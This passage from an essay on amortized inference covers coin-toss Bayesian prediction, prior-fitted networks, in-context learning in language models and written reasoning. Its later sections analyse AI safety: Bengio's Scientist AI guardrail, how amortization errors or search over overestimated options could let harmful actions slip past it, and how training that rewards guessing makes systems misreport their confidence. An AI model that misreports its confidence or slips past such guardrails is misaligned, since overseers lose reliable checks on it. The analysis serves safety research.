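Vision may make a learned first guess and then correct it for the individual image, as refinement methods do with an inference network's output. People can recognize many things within about 150 milliseconds of seeing an image, which leaves little time for signals to pass back and forth between brain areas. In *Hybrid predictive coding*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2023) propose that the first wave of signals from the eye performs amortized inference and that later feedback refines the result.

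In one model, a set of connections makes a first guess about the causes of an image. A second set predicts the image from those causes, and the model repeatedly adjusts the causes to reduce the prediction error. The first set learns to reproduce the adjusted causes, so after training its guesses are more accurate and need fewer corrections. The model makes few corrections for familiar images and more for uncertain ones. These results come from computer simulations, which show that such a system can work but not that the brain uses it.

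*3D Shape Perception Integrates Intuitive Physics and Analysis-by-Synthesis* (Yildirim, Siegel and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people on a task where learned shortcuts should work poorly. Participants saw an object completely covered by a cloth and chose which of two uncovered objects was underneath. In half of the 120 problems, the two choices were the same kind of object, such as two different chairs. On these harder problems, standard image-recognition networks did no better than chance, and extensive training on the task helped them little.

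Another model proposed a shape and orientation, simulated a cloth falling over it, compared the resulting image with the one shown, and used that comparison to choose its next proposal. This model matched people's accuracy and response times best, and only its performance correlated significantly with theirs on the hard problems. This suggests that people do extra computation on unfamiliar images and take more steps on harder ones. The study doesn't test whether people begin with a learned guess, because the model's search didn't start from one. To test that, researchers could train people on many cloth-covered objects. If practice builds a better first guess, people should respond faster to new objects under cloth, but speed up much less on objects hidden in some other unfamiliar way.

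## Language models and other networks that infer from context

Neural networks trained only to predict what comes next in a sequence get better at a kind of inference by practising it, as people do. If each training sequence comes from a different hidden task, such as tossing a coin of unknown bias, the best predictions follow from Bayes' rule. Language models learn from the same objective, but the tasks hidden in their training text are much harder to describe.

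### Why good prediction requires Bayesian updating

Suppose we train a network on coin tosses. For each training sequence we pick a new coin, whose probability of heads θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before each toss, the network receives the earlier results, but not θ, and outputs a probability q of heads. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

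Now take all the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, heads. The network's input is identical in all of them, so its output must be too. If a fraction f of these sequences continue with heads, the average loss is −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = f. A coin with bias θ produces this opening with probability θ³(1 − θ), so the fraction is

f = ∫ θ × θ³(1 − θ) dθ / ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

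After three heads in four tosses, the mean of the posterior over θ is 2/3. In general, h heads in n tosses give (h + 1)/(n + 2). The network can therefore learn to output the result of Bayesian updating without representing θ explicitly.

The same argument works for any family of hidden tasks. The best output is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For any other predictor q,

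average loss of q = lowest possible average loss + average of KL(p(next|past) || q(next|past))

A network that predicted the observed frequency of 3/4 instead of 4/6 would lose an extra 0.025 bits on average at this point. A network can output any probabilities for a finite list of symbols, so it has no approximation gap. If it also receives the whole sequence, all of its excess loss is amortization gap, measured on predictions instead of hidden causes.

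Binz and colleagues trace the result to a theorem Aitchison proved in 1975. They know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the best predictor, though in practice networks often come close.

The prior comes from the mix of training tasks. If half the training coins had a bias of 0.2 and the other half had a bias of 0.8, the same four tosses would make 0.8 sixteen times as likely as 0.2, and the best prediction would be 76% instead of 67%.

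Predictions for longer sequences can show how uncertain a network's posterior over the hidden task is, which a single prediction does not reveal. For example, before any toss, a predictor whose prior contains only a fair coin and one whose prior is uniform over all biases both give heads a probability of 1/2. But the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, and the second gives 1/3, because a first head makes a bias towards heads more likely.

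### Prior-fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned this result into a general method. Their prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs, learn from artificial datasets:

1. Draw a random function from a chosen prior.
2. Generate a dataset of inputs and outputs from it.
3. Hide some of the outputs, and train a transformer to predict them from the rest of the dataset.

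After training, the network takes a real dataset and a new input and gives a distribution for the output in one pass. A PFN predicts the output directly, while neural posterior estimation, which also trains on simulated data, infers the simulator's parameters. For continuous outputs, the network divides the range into bins and gives each bin a probability.

Since the researchers choose the prior, they can sometimes compute the correct answer. For Gaussian processes with known settings, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its loss was close to the exact predictor's on datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and the difference shrank as the network trained on more datasets.

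When the settings of the Gaussian process are unknown, the exact answer has no formula. Methods can still be ranked by their loss, because the difference between two methods' average losses equals the difference between their average divergences from the exact answer. By this measure, the PFN was closer to the exact answer than both standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times faster than one and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the other, which uses MCMC.

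*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists causal inference, tuning experiments and analyzing tables among the uses of PFNs. The best-known example is TabPFN, which learns from artificial tables and predicts missing entries in real ones, such as a diagnosis in a table of patients. The 2022 version was designed for tables of up to about 1,000 rows. Version 2 raised the limit to 10,000 in January 2025, and TabPFN-2.5 raised it to 50,000 later that year. On real tables, users can measure the predictions' accuracy but not their distance from the right posterior, because nobody knows the prior that produced the tables.

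### Small transformers compared with exact answers

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on several kinds of artificial sequence for which they could compute the exact Bayesian predictions. In one experiment, they trained one two-layer network on coins with every possible bias and another on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and tested both on coins of the second kind. Knowing that only two biases are possible should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, and the second network saved 2.293. The difference is well within the margin of error, so each network had learned the prior of its own training data.

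A harder task used sequences of 16 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and one with eight, and each value changed according to its own random rule. The table that assigned symbols to pairs was different for every sequence. A predictor that works out the pairs has only two small sets of rules to learn, instead of separate rules for all 16 symbols. After 1,024 symbols, the predictors had the following extra loss per symbol, compared with a predictor that was given the rules:

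| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134–0.143 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers | 0.040 |
| Exact Bayesian predictor | 0.038 |

The exact predictor's 0.038 bits are unavoidable because the rules remain slightly uncertain after 1,024 symbols. The rest is the amortization gap, about 0.1 bits for the small networks and 0.002 bits for the large ones. The large networks also trained on more sequences, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

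Some networks also have to infer which family of tasks they face. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) tested a transformer on mixtures of task families and found that it closely followed the exact Bayesian mixture. When the data were noisier, even the exact method needed more examples to identify the family.

The match with exact inference can weaken on sequences longer than those in training. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave transformers the rules of a new hidden Markov model in each sequence and compared the entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty, with the exact value. The average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps, 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. Another transformer of about the same size, trained for a comparison between architectures, had an error of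 0.049 bits even at the training length, so the smallest figure depends on details of the model and its training.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer came close to the exact Bayesian estimator under its training prior, and that on longer inputs it behaved like a Bayesian estimator that gives each observation less than full weight. In the coin example, halving the weight of each toss would turn three heads and one tail into 1.5 heads and 0.5 tails, and the predicted probability of heads would fall from 67% to 62.5%.

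### Correct updating under the wrong prior

A network can have almost no amortization gap and still predict badly if the new sequence comes from outside the training family. Feder and Urbanke tested this with 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values according to a fixed table that the network had learned in training. They then shuffled the symbols, which made the learned table wrong. After 1,024 symbols, the loss of the exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior was still 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the true rules, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. Imperfect amortization accounted for only 0.01 bits of the transformer's excess loss, and the wrong prior accounted for the rest. A longer sequence would not have helped much, because the calculated limit of the excess loss for an endless sequence was 2.237 bits per symbol.

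In another test, the hidden rules changed partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. Suppose a network trained on unchanging coins sees 80 heads in 100 tosses, then someone swaps the coin and the next 100 tosses include only 20 heads. The correct update under the training prior uses all 200 tosses and predicts heads with 50% probability, although recent tosses suggest about 20%. In the experiment, the exact predictor and the transformer both adapted slowly. When all the rules changed after 256 symbols, the exact predictor's extra loss at symbol 1,024 was 0.345 bits, compared with 0.350 bits for the transformer.

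Both tests required a precisely specified family of training tasks. Feder and Urbanke expect the comparison to break down for language models whose training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of tasks. In that case, there is no exact Bayesian predictor for the network to approximate.

### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigned "Polish" the highest probability. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that this ability comes from learning to predict long documents. Each document has a hidden concept, such as "biography", which affects all its sentences. To predict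 the next word, the model has to infer the concept from the earlier text.

Each example in a prompt provides more evidence about the shared concept, but prompts do not look like ordinary documents. A biography seldom jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name, so each jump is evidence against "biography". Suppose the content of each example favours the right concept over a rival by a factor of 6, while each jump favours the rival by a factor of 2. Each example then favours the right concept by a factor of 3, and five examples multiply the odds by 243. If each jump favoured the rival by a factor of more than 6, further examples would make the inference worse. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the most probable output becomes the right one if the evidence in each example outweighs the mismatch between prompts and ordinary documents for every rival concept.

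The proof assumes that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models and that the language model has learned their distribution perfectly, so it has no amortization gap. In experiments on artificial documents of this kind, larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss. Average training loss therefore doesn't determine how well a model handles prompts, which differ from the training documents.

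For real language models, nobody can calculate the right posterior, because the prior is spread over an enormous collection of text. But some properties hold for every Bayesian predictor of data whose order doesn't matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one of them, the martingale property, which requires that imagined data leave the average prediction unchanged. After three heads in four tosses, the right prediction is 2/3. If the predictor now generates a fifth toss itself, the next prediction is 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails. The average is

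2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

so the imagined toss has taught the predictor nothing, as it should. If the average changed, the model would be treating its own inventions as evidence.

Falck and colleagues had six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repeatedly continue sequences of coin tosses, numbers from a Gaussian, or short descriptions of patients. Given 50 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coin biases. Violations of Bayesian behavior were more frequent when the models generated 100 more tosses, and were also clear with the Gaussian numbers and the patients. In another test, uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank too slowly with more data for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

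These results are evidence against the view that the models treated the data as exchangeable, meaning that order is irrelevant, and then updated correctly. They do not rule out Bayesian inference under some other prior. Lists in ordinary text drift, repeat or end, so a perfect Bayesian predictor of text might predict that the hundredth item will differ from the first. Small errors also accumulate in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they kept the continuations fairly short. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, and the two that had been trained to follow instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did worse on the coins than the largest GPT-3 model.

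### Training language models on Bayesian answers

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task whose posterior they could calculate exactly. A simulated user chose among three flights that differed in departure time, duration, stops and price. The language model had to infer the user's preferences from these choices and predict which flights the user would pick next. There were only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a Bayesian program could update the probability of each one.

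The Bayesian program predicted 58% of new choices correctly after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would give 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 45% to 51%, and several smaller models did not improve. Human participants went from 39% to 47%. Giving the models 30 rounds instead of five, or instructing them to reason step by step, did not help much.

The researchers then trained three of the smaller models further, on either the user's actual choices or the Bayesian program's guesses. Accuracy after five rounds was as follows:

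| Model | Before | Trained on actual choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the guesses than from the right answers, even though the guesses were often wrong. A likely reason is that the guesses contain less noise. Suppose the evidence so far gives flight A a 60% chance of being the user's choice. The user will choose A in only 60% of such cases, and a learner needs many examples to find that pattern, whereas a program that always names its top choice gives the same answer every time. With unlimited data, a model trained on the actual choices would learn the correct probability of 60%. Training on the top choices would instead push the model's probability for A towards 100%, so higher accuracy here does not imply better calibration.

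The training also helped on other tasks. Models trained only on Bayesian guesses about flights improved from 36–41% to 59–66% accuracy on hotels, and from 43–59% to 69–73% on a shopping task with real products. This is a direct form of amortization, because the models learn to reproduce the results of an exact calculation, much as a chess network learns to reproduce the results of search. The training helps even where the calculation would be impractical, as in the shopping task.

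With 500 real people as users, the untrained models did well after a single round but did not improve further. Qiu and colleagues think this is because most people have predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights, which the models had already learned from text. People also chose inconsistently, which the Bayesian program did not account for, and the models trained on its guesses were more accurate than the program.

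### Errors that follow frequency

A limited network makes its largest errors on rare cases, as in the earlier Gaussian example. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) looks for the same pattern in language models. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The right answer depends only on the letters, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

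An exact decoder would be certain of the answer, so the frequency of the sentence would not matter, but it does matter if the network decodes imprecisely. Suppose the network's internal evidence favours the correct, rare sentence by 10 to 1 over a similar one that is 100 times as common. Combining this evidence with the sentences' frequencies gives odds of 10 to 1 for the wrong sentence. The network updates correctly, but its evidence is weaker than it needs to be, so it gives too much weight to how common each sentence is. People often make the opposite error, known as base-rate neglect.

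In 2024, the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate on common cases than on rare ones, and it used fewer reasoning tokens for them. Both models are now old, so these figures are not a guide to current accuracy.

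### Written reasoning as computation on the single case

A language model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, it makes many more passes than if it answered immediately, and later passes can use the intermediate results. This extra computation is per-case, because the model has to repeat it for the next question.

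Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, measured what this extra computation adds on a very simple problem. Models received one letter per conversation turn and then had to name which of two target letters had appeared more often. The basic version had 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. Seven recent models answered from the same conversation both directly and after reasoning.

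On average, the log loss of the models' direct answers was close to that of a 50–50 guess, and in most conditions it was slightly worse. A model can do worse than guessing if it gives high probability to wrong answers. For example, a model that gives 80% to one letter but is right only half the time has a loss of 0.92 nats, compared with 0.69 for always giving 50%.

Xue and colleagues estimated how much a target letter at each position shifted a model's preference. Every position should have the same weight. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence and the middle of the sequence had little. After the models reasoned, the weights were nearly equal and the answers were better. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters in order, wrote down running counts, and used those counts to answer.

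The amount of reasoning grew with the number of letters, and much less with how close the two counts were. The models also had to repeat this reasoning on every trial. In a separate experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation, answered without reasoning, and were told after each game whether they were right. Their answers became more confident but less accurate, and relied even more on the latest letters.

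The failure does not come from a basic limit of transformers. In Feder and Urbanke's coin experiments, two-layer networks needed only one pass to make nearly perfect predictions, which depend on the numbers of heads and tails. Those networks had trained on nothing else, whereas comparing two letters across dozens of conversational turns is presumably rare in a language model's training. Xue and colleagues suggest training models to do the count directly, which would require the extra training only once. They tested models that use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so the largest models may already do better. The models may also have a count but not use it when they answer directly, a possibility the experiment could not exclude.

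### Where the comparison with refinement fails

A language model's written reasoning resembles the refinement of an encoder's first answer, but the model has no separate p(x, z) to score each new answer. It can score a revised answer only with the network that produced the first one, unless the problem allows an outside check, such as running a program.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would gain nothing from written reasoning, because the reasoning adds no evidence to the prompt. Reasoning can help a real model when its immediate answer falls short of what the prompt already implies, as with the letters. However, the model's own text then becomes part of its input, so a mistaken count can make the final answer worse, and more reasoning doesn't necessarily improve it. The model can check a letter count against the original sequence. It can't check a user's unstated preferences this way, but Qiu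 and colleagues found that an intermediate step could still help. When they asked models to rate each preference from 1 to 5 and had a program choose the flight from those ratings, the choices were generally better than the models' direct recommendations.

The model also learns its reasoning procedure during training. No ELBO gradient determines the next step, so the model must have learned which steps are useful for which problems. If it learned this mostly on common problems, its reasoning can be least reliable on rare ones, which fits the results for o1.

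## What amortization errors mean for the beliefs of capable AI systems

Amortization is only one of several reasons a language model can give a wrong probability. Longer reasoning removes some errors but not others. To judge how accurate a more capable system's beliefs will be, we need to know which kinds of error it makes.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

In the example of the paper and the lamp, the eye receives 40 units of light, and the correct probability of white paper is 69%. An AI system could go wrong on this question in four ways:

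| Cause | Example | Does more computation on this case help? |
|---|---|---|
| Amortization error | The network answers 95% because it rarely met such readings in training | Yes. Working through the four combinations of paper and lamp gives 69% |
| Wrong world model | Only half the sheets here are white, so the right answer is 20% | No. An exact calculation with the old assumptions still gives 69% |
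| Missing evidence | The lamp has a dial that the system can't see | No. 69% is the best answer until someone reads the dial |
| Reporting habit | The system's internal estimate is 69%, but it answers "white" without qualification | Not reliably. The estimate was already right |

Training can produce a bad reporting habit even when the underlying estimate is good. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A system that is 30% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and zero if it admits doubt, so training on such scores teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing has the higher expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1. A system can also develop a habit of reporting too little confidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic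 Risks* (2025) gives the example of a sports pundit who deliberately makes cautious forecasts to avoid losing credibility.

The four causes partly overlap. An agent with tools can use computation to collect evidence, for instance by running a program instead of predicting its output. A wrong world model can also be an inference error on a larger scale. If the training data contained enough clues that only half the sheets are white, an ideal learner would have worked this out. Correcting the assumption later would mean reconsidering a large part of the data, which takes far more computation than is normally used for a single question.

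### Rare questions and identical copies

When a language model cannot tell several cases apart, its best shared output is the average over them. Suppose a model can't distinguish a rare kind of software change from a common one. The common kind works 95% of the time, the rare kind works 10% of the time, and one change in a hundred is rare. The model's best estimate that a change will work is then about 94%, which is calibrated over all changes but far too high for the rare ones. If the rare kind later makes up half of all changes, the model will still output 94%, although only about 53% of the changes will work.

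The error can also be underconfidence. If the common kind worked half the time and the rare kind almost always, the model would underestimate how often the rare kind works. In both cases, the model's estimate for the rare kind shifts towards its estimate for the common kind.

Researchers have tested some of these predictions in large language models:

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on rare questions | Tested. GPT-4 decoded improbable sentences much less accurately than probable ones, and o1 was also less accurate on rare cases |
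| Extra computation helps most on rare questions | Partly tested. o1 improved most on rare versions of tasks, but it differed from earlier models in more than its reasoning |
| Answers can be overconfident on unfamiliar questions | Partly tested. In the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues, direct answers were mostly slightly worse than a 50–50 guess, which requires confident mistakes |
| Copies of a model share its errors | Follows from the shared weights, but the amount of sharing after long reasoning needs measurement |

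None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effects in those models is uncertain.

The last prediction matters because companies run many copies of one model, and it is tempting to poll them in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. Given the same input, copies with the same weights compute the same probabilities. Their answers differ only because they sample different words or receive different prompts. Let b be the error that the copies share, and let s be the standard deviation of each copy's independent error. The average answer of n copies then has an expected squared error of

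b² + s²/n

If b is 20 percentage points and s is 10, one copy is typically off by 22 points, and the average of 100 copies is still off by 20.

Voting has the same limit. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 101 copies all succeed on the same 60% of questions and fail on the rest, their majority is right only 60% of the time. Voting can even do harm. If each copy has a 30% chance of finding the right answer to a question and otherwise makes the same mistake, the majority is almost certainly wrong. Voting works best when most attempts succeed and the failures are random. Training several networks separately may not help much either, since the five in Kwon and colleagues' driving simulator all overlooked the same obstacles.

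### Whether pressure for capability removes the gap

Developers have strong reasons to reduce these errors, because a system that misjudges its situation performs badly. Larger networks and more training can bring fast answers very close to the posterior, as Feder and Urbanke found on artificial sequences. A system can also reason in writing to apply more computation to high-stakes questions. On this view, a highly capable system will have accurate beliefs because it could not be so capable without them.

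Agents have improved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models and concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

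The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, for example from 24 hours to about 10 or 55.

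If a task consists of independent 15-minute steps and any mistake makes the whole task fail, an agent must succeed at each step 84% of the time to have a 50% chance of finishing an hour of work, and 99.3% of the time for 24 hours. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their first attempts may be much less reliable than this. The time horizon depends on both first answers and corrections, so a longer horizon doesn't show how much the amortization gap itself has shrunk.

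Progress is also harder to establish on work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have still improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. But reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

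Competition rewards accurate beliefs only as far as they affect measured performance. In the earlier even-odds bet that z is above 0, the sign-only network's estimate of 79% leads to the same choice as the correct 99.8%, so training on winnings from such bets would never correct it. The error would matter only for a bet worth taking at 99.8% but not at 79%.

A system with limited computation also has to leave some of its fast answers uncorrected. With just 30 yes-or-no facts, each known to be true, known to be false or unknown, there are about 206 trillion possible states of evidence. The system needs good answers only for the states it meets, but it has to pick out which of those need more thought. Suppose 1% of a million fast answers are seriously wrong, and a warning signal catches 90% of these along with 5% of the good answers. The system then reconsiders 58,500 answers and misses 1,000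 bad ones. If reconsideration always works, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, for about 6% of the computation needed to reconsider everything. However, if errors like the 1,000 that the signal missed become more common, the error rate will rise without a matching rise in warnings.

A system that saves its reasoning for high-stakes questions first needs to estimate the stakes, and this estimate may itself be a fast answer. Suppose reconsidering an action loses 1 unit of value and a disaster would lose 10,000. If the fast estimate of the risk is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1, so reconsidering doesn't seem worthwhile. But if the real risk is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 100. The error that makes the action look safe also prevents the check that could have caught it. A fixed rule, such as always reconsidering before deleting data, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on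 the estimate.

People also give more capable systems harder work, and a model's time horizon is by definition the task length at which it still fails half the time. A system could therefore improve on every fixed set of questions while its users keep relying on it near the limit of its ability. The capability argument is convincing for common questions that get quick feedback, but much weaker for rare questions whose answers nobody checks.

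### Direct and amortized optimization

Amortization may also have a safety advantage. In 2022 Beren Millidge, one of the researchers behind hybrid predictive coding, extended the distinction between per-case and amortized inference to AI systems in general:

- Direct optimization: for each new problem x, search for the answer y with the highest value
- Amortized optimization: learn a function f from a dataset of problems and good answers, then output f(x)

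A chess program that searches a tree of moves is a direct optimizer, and so is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation. A language model that predicts text and a network that plays chess without search are both amortized optimizers.

With more computation, a direct optimizer searches further and may find a solution unlike anything it has produced before, while an amortized optimizer gets closer to the distribution of answers in its training data. Millidge's example is a request for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, only people's speculation about what it might contain, so a better language model would imitate that speculation more faithfully. The model could have no amortization gap on its training data and still be unable to give the true answer.

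Millidge concluded that if safe behavior dominates the data, more computation should make an amortized system safer. The main remaining risk would be misgeneralization, where the system gives dangerous behavior more probability than the data justify. He also thought sudden jumps in ability were less likely, because amortized systems need so many examples.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the data can contain the unwanted solutions. Developers of reinforcement learning agents use extra computation mostly to generate more experience, and an agent that explores widely enough will find the same harmful strategies that a search would. Removing these from the data could be as hard as preventing a search from finding them.

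Others thought that a network might search internally. Nobody knows exactly what architecture this requires, and a language model that imitates people who plan may have learned some planning itself. Millidge thought powerful search was unlikely within a single pass because the number of layers is fixed, but he allowed that it could develop across passes as a model reads its own earlier output. Another reader defended him, arguing that a large network could have learned enough rules of thumb to act as if it had a goal without comparing alternatives.

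Millidge and a reader also disagreed about how predictable amortized systems are. Millidge argued that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data, should help forecast how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. The reader doubted this because the laws describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the ways new data might differ.

Finally, developers can easily combine the two kinds of optimization by using a network to propose options and a search to choose among them. Millidge expected this and thought advanced AI would probably be a mostly amortized hybrid. Agents that plan and try out alternatives during a long task are already closer to such a hybrid than to a pure predictor.

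A hybrid that searches over a network's estimates can be less reliable than the network alone, because the search favors options the network overestimates. Suppose every option is worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among 10 options averages about 1.5, and the highest among 1,000 averages about 3.2, all of it error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a similar problem in planning with overconfident world models, where the planner finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. An amortized system may be fairly safe near its training data, but a search can take it to the cases where its errors are largest.

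### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues hope to use amortized inference to build an AI that has accurate beliefs and no goals. The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has two parts. A world model generates causal theories, each with a probability proportional to

prior probability of the theory × probability of the data under the theory

A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A neural network, called the inference machine, then estimates the probability of any answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories.

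Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One gives a proposed action an 80% chance of causing harm, and the other gives it none. The average is 40%, but a model trained in the ordinary way might settle on one of the theories and output 80% or 0%. Bengio and colleagues want to use the averaged estimates as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

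Averaging over all the theories for every question would take far too long, so the inference machine learns to approximate the result from synthetic examples generated by the world model. Its training objective is optimized only when the network outputs the exact posterior, which is unique unless the question assumes something impossible. Under the proposal, the answers should therefore converge to the correct probabilities, according to the world model, as computation increases. The world model can generate unlimited examples, so the amount of real data doesn't limit how closely the network can approximate these probabilities.

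We can't infer from convergence in the limit how wrong a particular answer is at a given budget, or even whether a bigger budget will improve it. For example, letting the sign-only network also detect whether |x| exceeded 1.39 cut its average gap by two-thirds. But its mean for x = 1 moved from 0.564 to 0.320, further from the correct value of 0.5, and the gap there rose from 0.004 to 0.032 nats.

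The network can also miss a theory altogether. The proposal compares training to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which can measure the height of each place visited but can't rule out a higher peak elsewhere. Suppose the leading theory has 70% of the posterior and puts the risk of harm at 1%, while a theory that training never visited has the other 30% and puts the risk at 90%. The correct estimate is about 28%, but the network outputs 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing human theories to consider, which would prevent some omissions, but the network could still miss a theory that nobody has thought of.

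They treat small inaccuracies around a known theory as a separate problem, which they call "computational uncertainty" because more computation can reduce it. They propose putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities so that the guardrail could use a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. In the example of the missing theory, however, the network could have a narrow interval around 1%, since nothing in its training pointed to the other theory.

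Limited computation can even distort the world model, because the system may use its own inference machine to estimate how well each theory explains the data. Theories whose consequences are hard to compute then tend to get too little probability. According to the proposal, this can be useful. Chemists, for example, rely on approximate theories because nobody can solve the equations of quantum physics for large molecules. But a true theory can also get too little probability this way. Suppose two theories have equal priors and the data are twice as probable under the first. The first theory should get 67% of the posterior, but if the network estimates the probability of the data under that theory at a quarter of its true value, the theory's share falls to 33%. The amortization error is then part of the world model, and further reasoning that relies on the model will repeat it.

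Bengio is now developing the idea at LawZero, which he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). The main progress in 2026 is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the network that makes the predictions, called the Predictor. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to estimate what is true instead of imitating what people write. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world.

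There is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To be dangerous, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument is that such patterns are rare among networks at the start of training, and that training gives no direct signal towards them.

The Predictor can answer directly or with the help of an Explainer, a second amortized network that generates intermediate statements, such as a sketch of a proof. The Predictor evaluates whether these statements are true and averages over them. The Explainer's help can correct a poor first answer, but only if it generates the right statements, so the new answer may miss the same theories as the direct one.

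Bengio and colleagues leave out harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computation. One such mistake can be enough to get an answer past the guardrail, which compares the log odds of harm if the system gives the answer with the log odds if it withholds it. Suppose the risk of harm is 2% if the system answers and 1% if it doesn't. The log odds differ by 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer. If an amortization error lowers the estimated risk of answering to 1.2%, the difference shrinks to 0.18 and the guardrail lets the answer through.

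Amortization errors can also be coordinated. A network that can't distinguish a new kind of dangerous action from a familiar safe one will underestimate the harm in every question about it, even if the network has no goal. The safety argument holds only if such patterns are rare too, and only experiments on trained networks could establish whether they are. Those experiments may have to wait, because the paper sets out requirements for labelling the training data but no finished algorithm. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had also tried these inference methods only on specialized theories, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

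### Which answer is the belief

Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol, Q(y|x), for the Predictor's output whether or not the Explainer helped to produce it. This is convenient in a proof, but the two outputs can differ, and then it is unclear which one is the system's belief. In the earlier bet that z is above 1, the exact posterior gave 92%, while the sign-only network's estimate was 27% before refinement and 66% after one step, so whether the system believes that z is probably above 1 depends on which estimate counts as its belief.

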